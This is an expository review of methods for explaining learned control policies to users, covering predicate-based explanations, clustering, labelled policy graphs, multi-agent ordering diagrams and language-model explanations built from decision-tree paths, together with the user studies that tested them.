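# Explaining learned control policies to users, and testing whether the explanations work

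## Policies, explanations and the people who need them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. It may be a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a controller that cools a building. Its control policy, or policy, is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. Engineers write some policies by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is often a long array of numbers that the people who work beside the machine cannot interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to make such policies understandable. Explainable planning does the same for agents that compute their actions from a model of the world.

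### A robot on six squares

A grid of six squares, in two rows of three, is enough to define the terms. A robot can move north, south, east or west. The top right square holds a charger, the bottom right square is an open stairwell, and reaching either one ends the run. The robot loses one point for every move, gains ten for reaching the charger, and loses ten for falling down the stairs. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is and still loses a point.

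The state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. Here it is just the square the agent stands on. The points are the reward. With a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, the problem becomes a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of such problems. A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a|s).

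The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s now and follows its policy afterwards. For the best policy on this grid the Q-values are:

| Square | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Top middle | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Bottom left | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Bottom middle | 8 | 7 | −11 | 6 |

From the bottom middle square, going north scores 8, because two moves cost two points and the charger earns ten. Going east costs a point and ends in the stairwell. The best policy takes the largest number in each row. In the bottom left square north and east tie at 7, so the robot may do either, and a user who asks why it went north and not east is asking for a reason that does not exist. (Most real problems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below one, so that a reward counts for less the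 longer it takes to arrive. Here γ is one.)

### How an agent comes by its policy

A table-based learner starts with a blank version of this table and fills it in by moving about. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent landed in, the maximum is taken over that state's row, and the learning rate α sets how far the old entry shifts toward the new estimate. If α is 0.5 and all entries start at zero, the first move from the top middle square into the charger raises the entry for that move to 4.5, and the second raises it to 6.75. A later move north from the bottom middle square raises the entry for that move from 0 to about 2.9, so the value of reaching the charger spreads backwards across the grid.

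A neural-network learner replaces the table with a function that takes the state as numbers, often the pixels of an image, and outputs Q-values or action probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights by the same sort of correction. A planner needs no practice because it receives the transition and reward functions in advance. It searches through the consequences of possible actions and returns the plan or policy that scores best. Some planners repeat this search before every move, choosing one action at a time, so there is no stored policy to inspect.

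Anyone can read the sixteen-entry table, because it is short and its rows have names. Each entry in a million-row table is just as easy to read, but a reader can't see the overall pattern. A network has no rows to look up, because each weight affects decisions across many states, but anyone with access can run the network on a chosen state and see what it does. The planner falls somewhere in between. Its model often consists of named facts and actions that a person can follow, but the finished plan doesn't show the alternatives that the search rejected. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) suggests that the look-ahead itself could offer clues to a policy's goal.

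### Global and local, direct and second-hand

A global explanation describes how an agent behaves across many states, for example "in the bottom row the robot goes north, in the top row it goes east". A local explanation concerns one action in one state, such as "from the bottom middle square it went north because the stairwell was to the east". Research has favoured the global kind. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions, and only 13 that explain a particular stretch of behaviour. Saulières suspects that the neglect of sequences comes from the older field of explaining classifiers, where each decision is independent of the others.

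Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some agents have policies that are readable by design, such as a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the state that ends in an action. The policy is then its own explanation, so the two cannot differ, but the agent has to do its job with a policy in that form. The alternative is to leave the original agent unchanged and train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the agent's policy and that people can read. Saulières lists 54 works of the readable-by-design kind and 34 surrogates, half of which are decision trees. About a dozen of the 54 had aims other than interpretability and are in the survey because their form happens to be readable, so the first group's lead is smaller than it looks.

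A surrogate can be wrong, and fidelity measures how often the explanation, read as a rule, gives the action the policy takes. The two-part description of the grid robot above has a fidelity of 100 per cent if the robot breaks the tie in the bottom left square by going north. If it goes east instead, the description is right in three of the four squares, a fidelity of 75 per cent. If that robot always starts from the bottom left corner, it passes through only three squares on its way to the charger, and the description is right in two of them, a fidelity of 67 per cent. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which states were counted.

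### What people ask, and who asks

Three questions recur in work on explaining policies. "When do you do X?" asks for the conditions under which the agent takes an action, and needs a global explanation. For example, the grid robot goes north when it is in the bottom row. "What will you do when Y?" asks for a prediction, for one state or a class of states, such as that the robot will go north when it is next to the stairwell. "Why didn't you do X?" needs a contrastive explanation, which compares what the agent did with what the user expected. For the grid robot, this means comparing the Q-value of going north, which is 8, with that of going east, which is −11. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers all three questions in words.

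Different people can ask the same question about a policy for different purposes. A co-worker who shares a bench with a robot mostly needs to know what it is about to do. An operator is responsible for the equipment and, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, wants reassurance about the controller's intentions and insight into its failures, especially when the policy has found an unexpected approach. A developer checks the policy before release and traces faults afterwards. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort these needs into debugging and teaming, and warn against judging an explanation without saying which one it is for. An explanation that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an end user decide how much to trust the machine.

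Until recently there was little evidence of what people would ask a robot. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The most common were about the details of what the robot had done (21.4 per cent), followed by questions about its abilities (12.6 per cent). Why-questions, the main focus of explanation research, made up 9.8 per cent. Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question they had written. Questions about potential problems ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?") were rated highest, at 4.01 on a five-point scale, while why-questions had the second-lowest score, 3.58.

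The questions that people rated highest are similar to "What will you do when Y?", which a description of the robot's policy can answer. The most frequent questions, such as whether the robot switched off the washing machine this morning, have to be answered from its log, because even a good description of the policy doesn't record what the robot did.

The questions people asked varied with their experience of robots. The 76 participants with little experience devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to execution details, against 15.7 per cent among the other 24, who asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. The difference was larger between people who had read a written report, for whom execution details made up 36 per cent of questions, and those who had watched a video, for whom the figure was 16 per cent. Participants were imagining a robot at home, and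 only four had ever programmed one, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a factory operator would ask. They do suggest that a system built only to answer "why" would leave most of its users' questions unanswered.

### True, understood, liked

An explanation can succeed in three separate ways. It can describe the policy accurately, which researchers call fidelity. Users can understand it, so that it improves their mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the agent works and what it will do. Researchers test this with tasks that have a correct answer, such as predicting the agent's next action. Users can also like the explanation, rating it as clear, satisfying or convincing on a scale.

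The evidence suggests that the three do not rise and fall together, so ratings, which are by far the easiest to collect from users, may be a poor substitute for the other two. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in the video game Ms. Pacman, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

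| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence naming the next action was true to the policy by construction, since it reported what the agent was going to do. Users felt they understood it almost as well as the video, but with it they did little better than chance. When they said they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right 20.8 per cent of the time. The reward chart, which people rated worst, produced the second-best results. A single action is a thin basis for guessing a goal, and the method was never designed for that purpose, which explains the low score but not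 why users failed to notice that they were guessing. Each person answered only four questions per method, so individual scores are noisy, but the mismatch between ratings and results is large.

Users can also like explanations that are false. A language model asked to explain a robot may hallucinate, producing a fluent but false statement about the state or the agent, and Wachowiak and colleagues expect this wherever the model has no access to the robot's real records. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, leaves out human ratings because people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. It computes scores for fidelity and stability instead. These scores guard against persuasive falsehoods, but they cannot show that anyone learned anything from an explanation, and the 2025 result for the next-action sentence shows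 that a true statement may convey very little.

Most of the literature has not reached this problem. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 tested their method on users. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, found a similar proportion, 16 of 74.

### Three kinds of task

How hard it is to explain a policy depends a good deal on the task. A grid world is a larger version of the six squares. It has a countable set of states, features with obvious names ("next to the stairwell"), and no time limit, so a person can study a position for as long as they like before the agent moves.

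In tasks with continuous dynamics, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the state consists of measurements like position, speed and angle, so there are infinitely many states. The features still have names, but somebody has to choose a threshold for a phrase like "leaning too far". The controller also acts many times a second, so the moment a user wants to ask about is over before they can ask.

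In industrial inspection, a robot checks parts or equipment for faults using readings from cameras and other sensors. Someone must connect these raw inputs, which include thousands of unnamed pixels, to the conditions that matter to staff and that they have words for, such as "the part is within reach". Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put the time available for a decision at milliseconds for a physical robot and up to minutes for a building's control system. They also point out that part of a real machine's state goes unobserved, such as wear in a motor or build-up in a pipe. An explanation based on the sensor readings will leave out whatever the sensors don't detect.

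## Describing a policy as conditions in plain words

Autonomous Policy Explanation, a method that Hayes and Shah published in 2017, connects sensor readings to conditions that staff have words for. Someone who knows the work writes a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, each with a phrase attached. The system answers questions about the controller by combining these phrases. It needs only a record of what the controller did, so it works for hand-written rules, a table of Q-values or a neural network, and Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on each of these. Much of the later work on describing policies in words either builds on this method or tries to fix its faults.

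### From a log to a sentence

The method has five steps.

1. While the controller runs, the system logs each state and the action that the controller chose.
2. A person writes the predicates. Each one is a short piece of code that returns true or false for a state, with a phrase for each result, such as "the feed is on" and "the feed is off".
3. The system applies the predicates to every logged state, which turns a long list of numbers into a short row of yeses and noes. It counts how often each action went with each row.
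4. For the action in question, it collects the rows in which that action is the most frequent choice. It then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true of those rows and false of the others. For this it uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s that engineers also use to simplify digital circuits.
5. A template turns the expression into a sentence, with "and" and "or" between the phrases.

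As a constructed example, take a robot at the end of a parts feeder that can either inspect a part or wait. It has three predicates: "the feed is on", "a part is detected" and "the part is within reach". The robot works out whether a part is within reach from the position its camera reports, so it never registers a part as reachable without detecting it. The log of one shift might look like this:

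| Feed on | Part detected | Part reachable | Logged moments | Most frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 220 | inspect (212 times) |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | wait |
| yes | no | no | 310 | wait |
| no | yes | yes | 15 | wait |
| no | yes | no | 10 | wait |
| no | no | no | 140 | wait |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | none |
| no | no | yes | 0 | none |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the robot inspects in 111 and waits in 110, 100, 011, 010 and 000. The log contains no case of 101 or 001. Since no evidence bears on them, the algorithm may count them either way, whichever gives the shorter expression. (Logicians call them don't-care terms.)

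The algorithm sets aside the combinations in which the robot waits, and merges any two of the rest that differ in a single digit. 111 and 101 merge into 1–1, and 101 and 001 merge into –01, where the dash means "either 0 or 1". Neither result merges further. Only 1–1 covers the case in which the robot inspects, so the algorithm keeps it and discards –01. The sentence no longer needs "detected" and becomes "I inspect the part when the feed is on and the part is within reach".

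If the camera always has to detect a part before the robot registers it as reachable, no unseen case can contradict the shorter sentence, and the missing phrase would have added nothing. The shorter sentence can mislead when a combination is absent from the log by accident, or when the equipment changes. For example, if a technician adds a proximity sensor, the robot may register a part within reach that the camera has missed. The sentence implies that the robot will inspect the part, but nobody has seen what the policy does in that state. Putting "detected" back doesn't solve this, because people will tend to read "when" as "only when" and conclude that the robot will wait, which is also a guess. It is safer to say that the log contains no such case.

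The top row of the table also loses some information. The robot waited in 8 of the row's 220 moments, perhaps because its image storage was full. No predicate covers storage, so the answer leaves out these exceptions.

### Answering the three questions

The system can also answer questions such as "What will you do when the feed is off?" It matches the words of the question to a predicate, finds the rows that satisfy it and reports the most frequent action. The robot waits in all three logged rows where the feed is off, so the answer is "I wait". If the user asks about the feed being on, the matching rows contain different actions, so the answer has to give a condition for each. The robot inspects the part if it is within reach and otherwise waits.

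A system can also answer this kind of question without logical reduction. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extends the method to teams of agents under central control, compares two ways to do this. The simpler one lists every action available to the agents in the matching states. The other gives a shorter answer by reporting only the most frequent of the actions relevant to the predicates in the question.

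Answering "Why didn't you inspect the part?" requires comparing the current row with the rows in which the robot inspects. If the current row is 110, it differs from 111 only in the last digit, so the answer is "because the part is not within reach".

Dropping the detection predicate matters more when dirt covers the camera while a part lies right in front of the robot. The robot detects no part, and therefore no part within reach, so the row is 100. This differs from the shortened expression, 1–1, again only in the last digit, so the worker is told that the part is not within reach. Moving the part closer doesn't help. A comparison with the full row, 111, would also have named detection and might have led the worker to check the lens. Hayes and Shah present fault diagnosis by non-experts as one use of their system, and the shortest accurate answer may be the wrong one to give for that purpose.

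All three answers are also limited to the immediate situation. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that such answers leave out the agent's goals and longer-term behaviour. For example, "I went north because I was next to the stairwell" doesn't mention the charger. Their method lets the user propose goals the agent might have, and checks how consistent the logged behaviour is with each one.

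### The cost of more predicates

Three predicates give 2³ = 8 combinations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. The work of simplifying these combinations grows even faster. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, put it at 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, which is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty. Faster programs for simplifying logic have existed since the 1980s, but they don't guarantee the shortest expression.

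The other difficulty is that the log covers few of the possible combinations of predicates, and a faster program wouldn't change that. A log of 10,000 steps, roughly the length that Terra and colleagues used, can contain at most 10,000 of the about one million combinations of twenty predicates. More than 99 per cent of the combinations would be don't-care terms. Some of these would be impossible, but others would be situations the agent hadn't met yet, and the reduction treats both alike.

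The method can fail in a different way when it has few predicates. When Terra and colleagues ran the 2017 method with one high-or-low predicate per feature, it produced no answer for the pole-balancing task, CartPole, or for Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. If an agent has taken an action at least once in every combination of predicate values, no condition separates the moments when it takes that action from the rest. Their version ran the reduction separately on each action's full log, including rare choices. Assigning each combination only to its most frequent action should prevent most of these failures, but the answers then omit the rare choices, as they did for the inspection robot.

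### Clustering instead of exact logic

Terra and colleagues replace the exact reduction with a summary of what usually happens. Their method also produces its own predicates. For each feature of the state, it trains a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, and it uses the values at which the tree splits as thresholds. A tree with five leaves gives five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Splitting each feature at its median would often put nearly identical states on opposite sides, because the median often falls where the data are densest.

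The method converts the levels to evenly spaced numbers between −1 and 1, which puts "low" nearer to "medium" than to "high". This suits the next step, K-means clustering, which groups points that lie close together. To explain an action, the method clusters all the logged states in which the agent took it, writes one condition for each cluster, and joins the conditions with "or".

Few clusters are uniform, so an inclusion threshold sets the share of each cluster that the condition must describe. Suppose a cluster holds ten moments at which the robot at the feeder inspected a part. The feed was on and the part was within reach in all ten, but the belt speed was low in seven, medium in two and high in one. With the threshold at 70 per cent, the method keeps only the most common combination, which covers seven moments, and the condition includes "belt speed is low". With the threshold at 90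 per cent, it keeps two combinations with different belt speeds, so the condition leaves out belt speed. A lower threshold gives a more specific condition but describes less of what the agent did.

Terra and colleagues tried thresholds from 10 to 100 per cent on CartPole, Mountain Car, and simulations of a moon landing and of mobile-phone masts. With a 10 per cent threshold, 14.2 per cent of the logged states matched none of the conditions for any action, while at 100 per cent every state matched at least one. They settled on 70 per cent, where the conditions agreed best with what the agents did.

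A language model enters only at the start, when it translates the user's question into a database query that selects part of the log. A fixed template writes the answer. (The team also tried having language models put the selected data into words, but the models left some of it out.)

The computation needed for clustering grows in proportion to the number of predicates, and the method always produces an answer, but its explanations do not cover every state. In the moon-landing task, with two levels per feature, they averaged 24.4 conditions, compared with 56.9 for the 2017 method, but 17.2 per cent of states fitted none of them. The exact reduction covered every state and matched the agent's actions slightly better.

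Clustering doesn't guarantee a short answer either. In the phone-mast simulation, the agent tilts antennas up or down to improve the signal. The explanation for "When will you uptilt?" starts with a condition that combines five features, including interference, signal strength and the current tilt. That condition has a frequency of 19.31 per cent, the next has 4.22 per cent, and more conditions follow. Terra and colleagues measured such explanations in several ways but did not test them on users.

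### Graphs with labelled states

A policy graph shows what happens after the agent acts, which a list of conditions leaves out. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads from one node to another. Earlier policy graphs had no text on their nodes, which made them hard for non-specialists to use. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) adds this text. Its system, CAPS, first appeared in 2022.

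CAPS needs no more than 500 logged steps. It scatters artificial points evenly across the space of possible states and trains a decision tree to tell them apart from the real ones. The branches that contain mostly real states mark the regions where the agent spends its time, and these become the nodes. Cutting the tree off at a lower height gives fewer and broader nodes. The system picks the height l that minimises

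V(l) + H(l) + λN(l)

V(l) measures how far the nodes' values differ from those predicted from the graph's arrows. H(l) is the average entropy of the actions within a node, which is zero if the agent takes the same action throughout the node and rises as its choices become more mixed. N(l) is the number of nodes, and λ is the penalty for each one. A person can override the choice and ask for a larger or smaller graph.

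CAPS builds its labels from predicates that a person has written, but it drops the Quine–McCluskey step. It includes a predicate if it holds in more than a set share of the node's states. The user also has to sort the predicates into groups whose members exclude each other, such as "moving slowly" and "moving quickly". If two predicates from one group are both common in a node, CAPS joins them with "or". Liu and colleagues found that with the 2017 method, as they applied it, a single exception could remove a predicate from the label, and one CartPole node got no label. CAPS produced a label for that node, but it included the condition that the cart is moving "either left or right", which rules out almost nothing.

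In the Mountain Car graph, the car alternates between left, right and no acceleration at the bottom of the valley, and stops accelerating once it is high on the left slope, where gravity pulls it back down. A red outline marks the left-slope node as critical, meaning that the agent strongly prefers one action there. The graph gives users information they would probably not get from a picture of the valley alone, which would lead them to expect the car to accelerate towards the flag on the right.

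Liu and colleagues showed each of 163 online workers one kind of graph or no graph. They also showed them a still image of the car and asked which node the image matched and what the agent would do next.

| Graph shown | Workers | Correct node | Correct next action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Unlabelled graph (Topin and Veloso, 2019) | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with images (Zahavy and colleagues, 2016) | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
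| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80 per cent for CAPS and 10 per cent for the next best method, which doesn't match these results. CAPS's advantage is large, and the test's answers could be marked right or wrong. But neither of the other graphs had any text on it, so the result is stronger evidence for labels than for the way CAPS forms its nodes. Adding the same phrases to an older graph would have made the comparison fairer. The workers also found out which node was correct before they chose an action, so the 87 per cent doesn't depend on whether they could find it themselves.

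In another study, students used a tool that showed the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure if the agent did something else. In Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students were more confident afterwards that they understood the agent, 8 were less confident, and 15 gave the same rating. The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the tool's answers and how much from spending time with the task.

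### Robots that act separately

The methods so far assume one agent, or one controller that sees everything its agents see. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams in which each robot has its own policy, sees only its surroundings and keeps its own log. The logs cannot simply be merged, because the robots share no clock. If one robot's log contains task B and another's contains task C, there may be no way to tell which came first.

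Their solution is a diagram of the order in which tasks must have happened. Suppose robot 2 logs task A and then task C, robot 4 logs C and then D, and robot 3 logs only B. Robots 2 and 4 did C together, so their logs meet at that point, and the diagram has an arrow from A to C and another from C to D. Task B has no arrow to or from any of them. The system separates what it knows from what it doesn't by using "must" and "may":

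- When do robots 2 and 4 do task C? Task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.
- Why don't they do C when only A is complete? Task B may need to be complete.
- What happens after C? Task D does, and task B may.

For the "when" and "why not" questions, the system collects diagrams from many runs and applies Quine–McCluskey to them, much as Hayes and Shah do to logged states. It treats uncertain conditions as true during the reduction to avoid missing a dependency. Saying that A "must" come before C may overstate the evidence, because a log can show that A came first every time but not that C would have been impossible without it.

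In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, the average diagram had only 8 nodes, while a set of policy graphs, one for each robot, had 534. But each diagram covers a single run, and the graphs covered 100 runs. All 100 diagrams in that simulation were different, so a user who sees one learns only one way the mission can go. In a warehouse simulation with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that the answer to a "when" question contained 153 "may" conditions and no "must" conditions. That answer was accurate, and shorter than the 267 conditions from the rival method, but still unusable.

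Boggess and colleagues ran two user studies with volunteers from university mailing lists. Each participant used both the new method and a competing one, in an order that varied from person to person.

In one study, 20 people used summaries of a robot team's behaviour to answer questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, each with a table of which robot did what and a list of ordering rules. The alternative showed a separate graph for each robot. People averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs. Their ratings hardly differed, even though they knew how well they had done before they gave them. Of seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness scored significantly higher with the new summaries.

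In the other study, 21 people read answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions and predicted what the robots would do. The researchers compared the new explanations with those from the 2017 method, which they applied to each robot separately before pooling the results. People predicted better with the new explanations for all three types of question, by more than two standard deviations each time, and took no longer to answer. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

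Effects that large are rare in user studies, and the study's design probably accounts for part of them. People could answer "maybe" to the "why not" questions, and in the "what" questions they had to select every task that could occur. Only the new explanations included uncertain conditions, so people with the older kind had little reason to choose "maybe". The study is good evidence that users can understand and use a "may" condition, but weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, since each person answered only two questions of each type per method.

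### Choosing the predicates and the length

More predicates allow finer distinctions, but the number of combinations that matter is smaller than 2ⁿ. For Mountain Car, Liu and colleagues wrote ten predicates, five for the car's position and five for its movement. If exactly one in each group is true at a time, only 25 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. Treating position as one feature with five levels, as Terra and colleagues would, removes the impossible combinations. Boggess and colleagues reduce the number by using only the predicates relevant to the question, but a person who knows the task has to decide which those are.

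Finer levels also make answers longer. Going from two levels to six in Terra and colleagues' tests raised the average number of conditions from 14.8 to 21.3, but the number that appeared under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.6, so the answers contradicted each other less often. Every method has a setting that limits length, such as the penalty per node in CAPS or the maximum number of clusters, but designers usually set it using computed scores. Liu and colleagues also tested graphs of several sizes on their online workers, and the size their formula had chosen gave the best balance between how well people understood the graph and how mixed the actions were within its nodes. For a spoken answer on a factory floor, the limit is probably one or two conditions, and the system should then add how often they apply, so the listener knows there are others.

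The result depends most on who writes the predicates. In the 2017 method, the answer can only include distinctions that the writer thought of. CAPS depends less on the predicates because it forms its nodes before it applies any words, so a poor set makes the labels worse but doesn't affect the graph's accuracy. Thresholds taken from data separate the agent's actions better, but they may mean nothing to the reader. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a "high sugar" predicate whose cut-off is whatever value a decision tree produced.

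The phone mast example shows how the two can conflict. Terra and colleagues imagine an expert who calls a signal-to-noise ratio high when it is above 13 decibels, while the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10. In their simulation, the agent also earns part of its reward when the ratio is above 13. An engineer who reads "the ratio is high" without a number will assume it means above 13 and misjudge what the agent does between 10 and 13. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the person who needs the explanation choose the wording. That person proposes a set of predicates, sees scores for how readable and reliable the resulting graph is, and revises the set until the balance is acceptable.

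A language model might do some of this work. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which rewrites a neural network's policy as a short logic program, uses a fixed set of predicates but suggests that a generative model could propose them. Its experiment tested part of this idea by having the language model Claude propose repairs to three sets of rules. The repairs were accepted or rejected based on an exact calculation of the reward, so a bad proposal could do no harm. That check works only on tasks small enough for exact calculation, and a higher reward doesn't make a predicate easier to understand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which learns logical rules from an agent's behaviour, still starts from user-defined predicates.

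## Having a language model write the explanation

A large language model can write a whole explanation, whereas a template can only join phrases that somebody has already written. The model can also add information those phrases leave out, such as the goal an agent seems to be pursuing. However, it may base that goal on general knowledge of similar tasks when the agent is doing something else. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this risk by giving the model a decision tree's path to the action as its only account of how the agent behaves. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this approach, and *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) reported early tests with people.

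### From the policy to a path

The system starts by training a decision tree to imitate the policy. A log of the policy's own behaviour isn't enough training data. Suppose the robot on the six squares always starts in the bottom left corner, goes north, and then goes east twice, so its log never includes the bottom middle square. If the tree makes one mistake and sends the robot east from the start, the robot ends up on that square, beside the stairwell, where the tree has no examples to go on.

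DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 whose name is short for "dataset aggregation", fills such gaps:

1. Train a tree on the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there.
2. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the original policy on those states to see what it would have done.
4. Add the results to the training data, train a new tree, and repeat.

Zhang and colleagues present their method as needing only observed states and actions, but its third step requires access to the running policy, so an old log of the kind Hayes and Shah's method uses would not be enough.

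Once the tree exists, the system can explain an action by following the branches that match the current state. The tests along the way form the decision path. In a search-and-rescue task, one path that led an engineer robot to move east contained about thirty tests, most of them negative, such as "room (3, 2) doesn't contain rubble". Many tests concerned rubble, and one showed that a room to the east contained some, so a reader could infer that the engineer was going there to clear it.

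The system then builds a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, a note on how to read the path, three example explanations by a human expert, and the path and action to explain. Only the last part changes from one question to the next. The task description also has to prevent some of the language model's mistakes. For example, it specifies that rubble doesn't block movement, because the models tended to treat rubble as an obstacle.

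The system gives no explanation when the tree's action differs from the policy's. The trees matched the policy 83 to 100 per cent of the time in search and rescue, 78 per cent in Pacman and 75 per cent in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must find an object. A Pacman user would therefore get no explanation for about 22 per cent of moves.

Even when the tree and the policy choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. A tree with the single test "is the robot in the bottom row?" correctly sends the six-square robot north from the bottom middle square, but its path includes nothing about the stairwell. If a language model is given only this path, its explanation of why going north was a good idea will be a guess.

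### When the agent isn't doing the obvious thing

The search-and-rescue task has 20 rooms, an engineer robot that clears rubble, and a medic robot that rescues victims, some of whom lie under the rubble. Zhang and colleagues wrote three behaviours for the robots by hand, so they knew the true reason for every action. Under "rescue", the robots deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under "search", they explore every room first. Under "fixed", they follow a set route and ignore everything else. The researchers didn't test any learned policies, which may be harder for a decision tree to copy.

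The researchers compared three prompts for GPT-4. One contained the path, another contained a sample of the agent's past states and actions, and the third contained no record of behaviour beyond the current state and action. A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each combination of behaviour and situation. GPT-4 then predicted the agent's next action from each explanation.

| What GPT-4 got right | Behaviour | Situation | Path | Past states and actions | No record |
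|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Rescue | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Strategy | Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Strategy | Fixed | Any | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Next action | Rescue | Ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Next action | Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Next action | Rescue | Short-term goal | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Next action | Search | Short-term goal | 80% | 45% | 50% |
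| Next action | Fixed | Any | 40% | 65% | 35% |

In an ambiguous state, the search and rescue behaviours produce the same action now but different actions next. For example, an engineer may move east on its way either to a pile of rubble or to an unexplored room. Without the path, GPT-4 treated the agent as rescuing, so it did fairly well when that was true and failed every time the agent was searching. Adding examples of the agent's past actions didn't change this, but adding the path did, because a searching agent's path consists mostly of tests of whether rooms are unexplored. The path was less useful for identifying exactly where a searching agent was going, which GPT-4 got right in only 35 per cent of ambiguous states.

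Some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts. GPT-4 received the path as sentences, while the other two prompts described the rooms in rows of ones and zeros to save space. Also, only the path prompt for this task warned that the agent might not be acting optimally, which could itself have discouraged GPT-4 from assuming a rescue.

With the path prompt, GPT-4 did worst at predicting the next action for short-term goals under the rescue behaviour, where it was right in only 8 of 20 cases. In these states the agent achieves its goal with the current action, for example by clearing the rubble in its room. The path contains only the tests that led to that action, so it gives little information about what comes next. The other prompts described the whole grid, including any other rubble the robots had found. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current state to the path prompt but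 have not tested this. Accuracy fell less under the search behaviour, probably because its path covers the status of many rooms, including some the agent has yet to explore.

The fixed route shows that a correct prediction can be weak evidence of understanding. GPT-4 predicted 65 per cent of the agent's next moves from past states and actions, because the agent tended to go north and south, but it never identified the reason for those moves.

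Explanations based on the path also contained fewer hallucinations than the others. Giving GPT-4 past states and actions sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no record at all, apparently because it made fewer claims about the agent when it had less information.

In a broader comparison, the newer model GPT-4o ranked explanations from four language models against the known reasons. It usually ranked the path version first, but not always. For the correctness of GPT-4's explanations in Pacman, it ranked the version with no record first 40 per cent of the time and the path version first 32 per cent of the time.

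### A test with 29 people

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, most of them university students. Participants watched animations of the robots without knowing which behaviour the robots were following. They predicted a robot's next action, read an explanation, and then predicted again. Each explanation was either GPT-style text based on the path, text based on past states and actions, the path alone, put into a template, or text written by a human expert.

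The results are odds ratios. If someone has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance, and a ratio of 14 raises them to 14 to 1, a 93 per cent chance. The paper gives the same three ratios in its main text and appendix, but matches them to different comparisons.

| Path explanation compared with | Odds ratio in main text | Odds ratio in appendix |
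|---|---|---|
| Text based on past states and actions | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Path in a template | 18.14 | 4.01 |
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |

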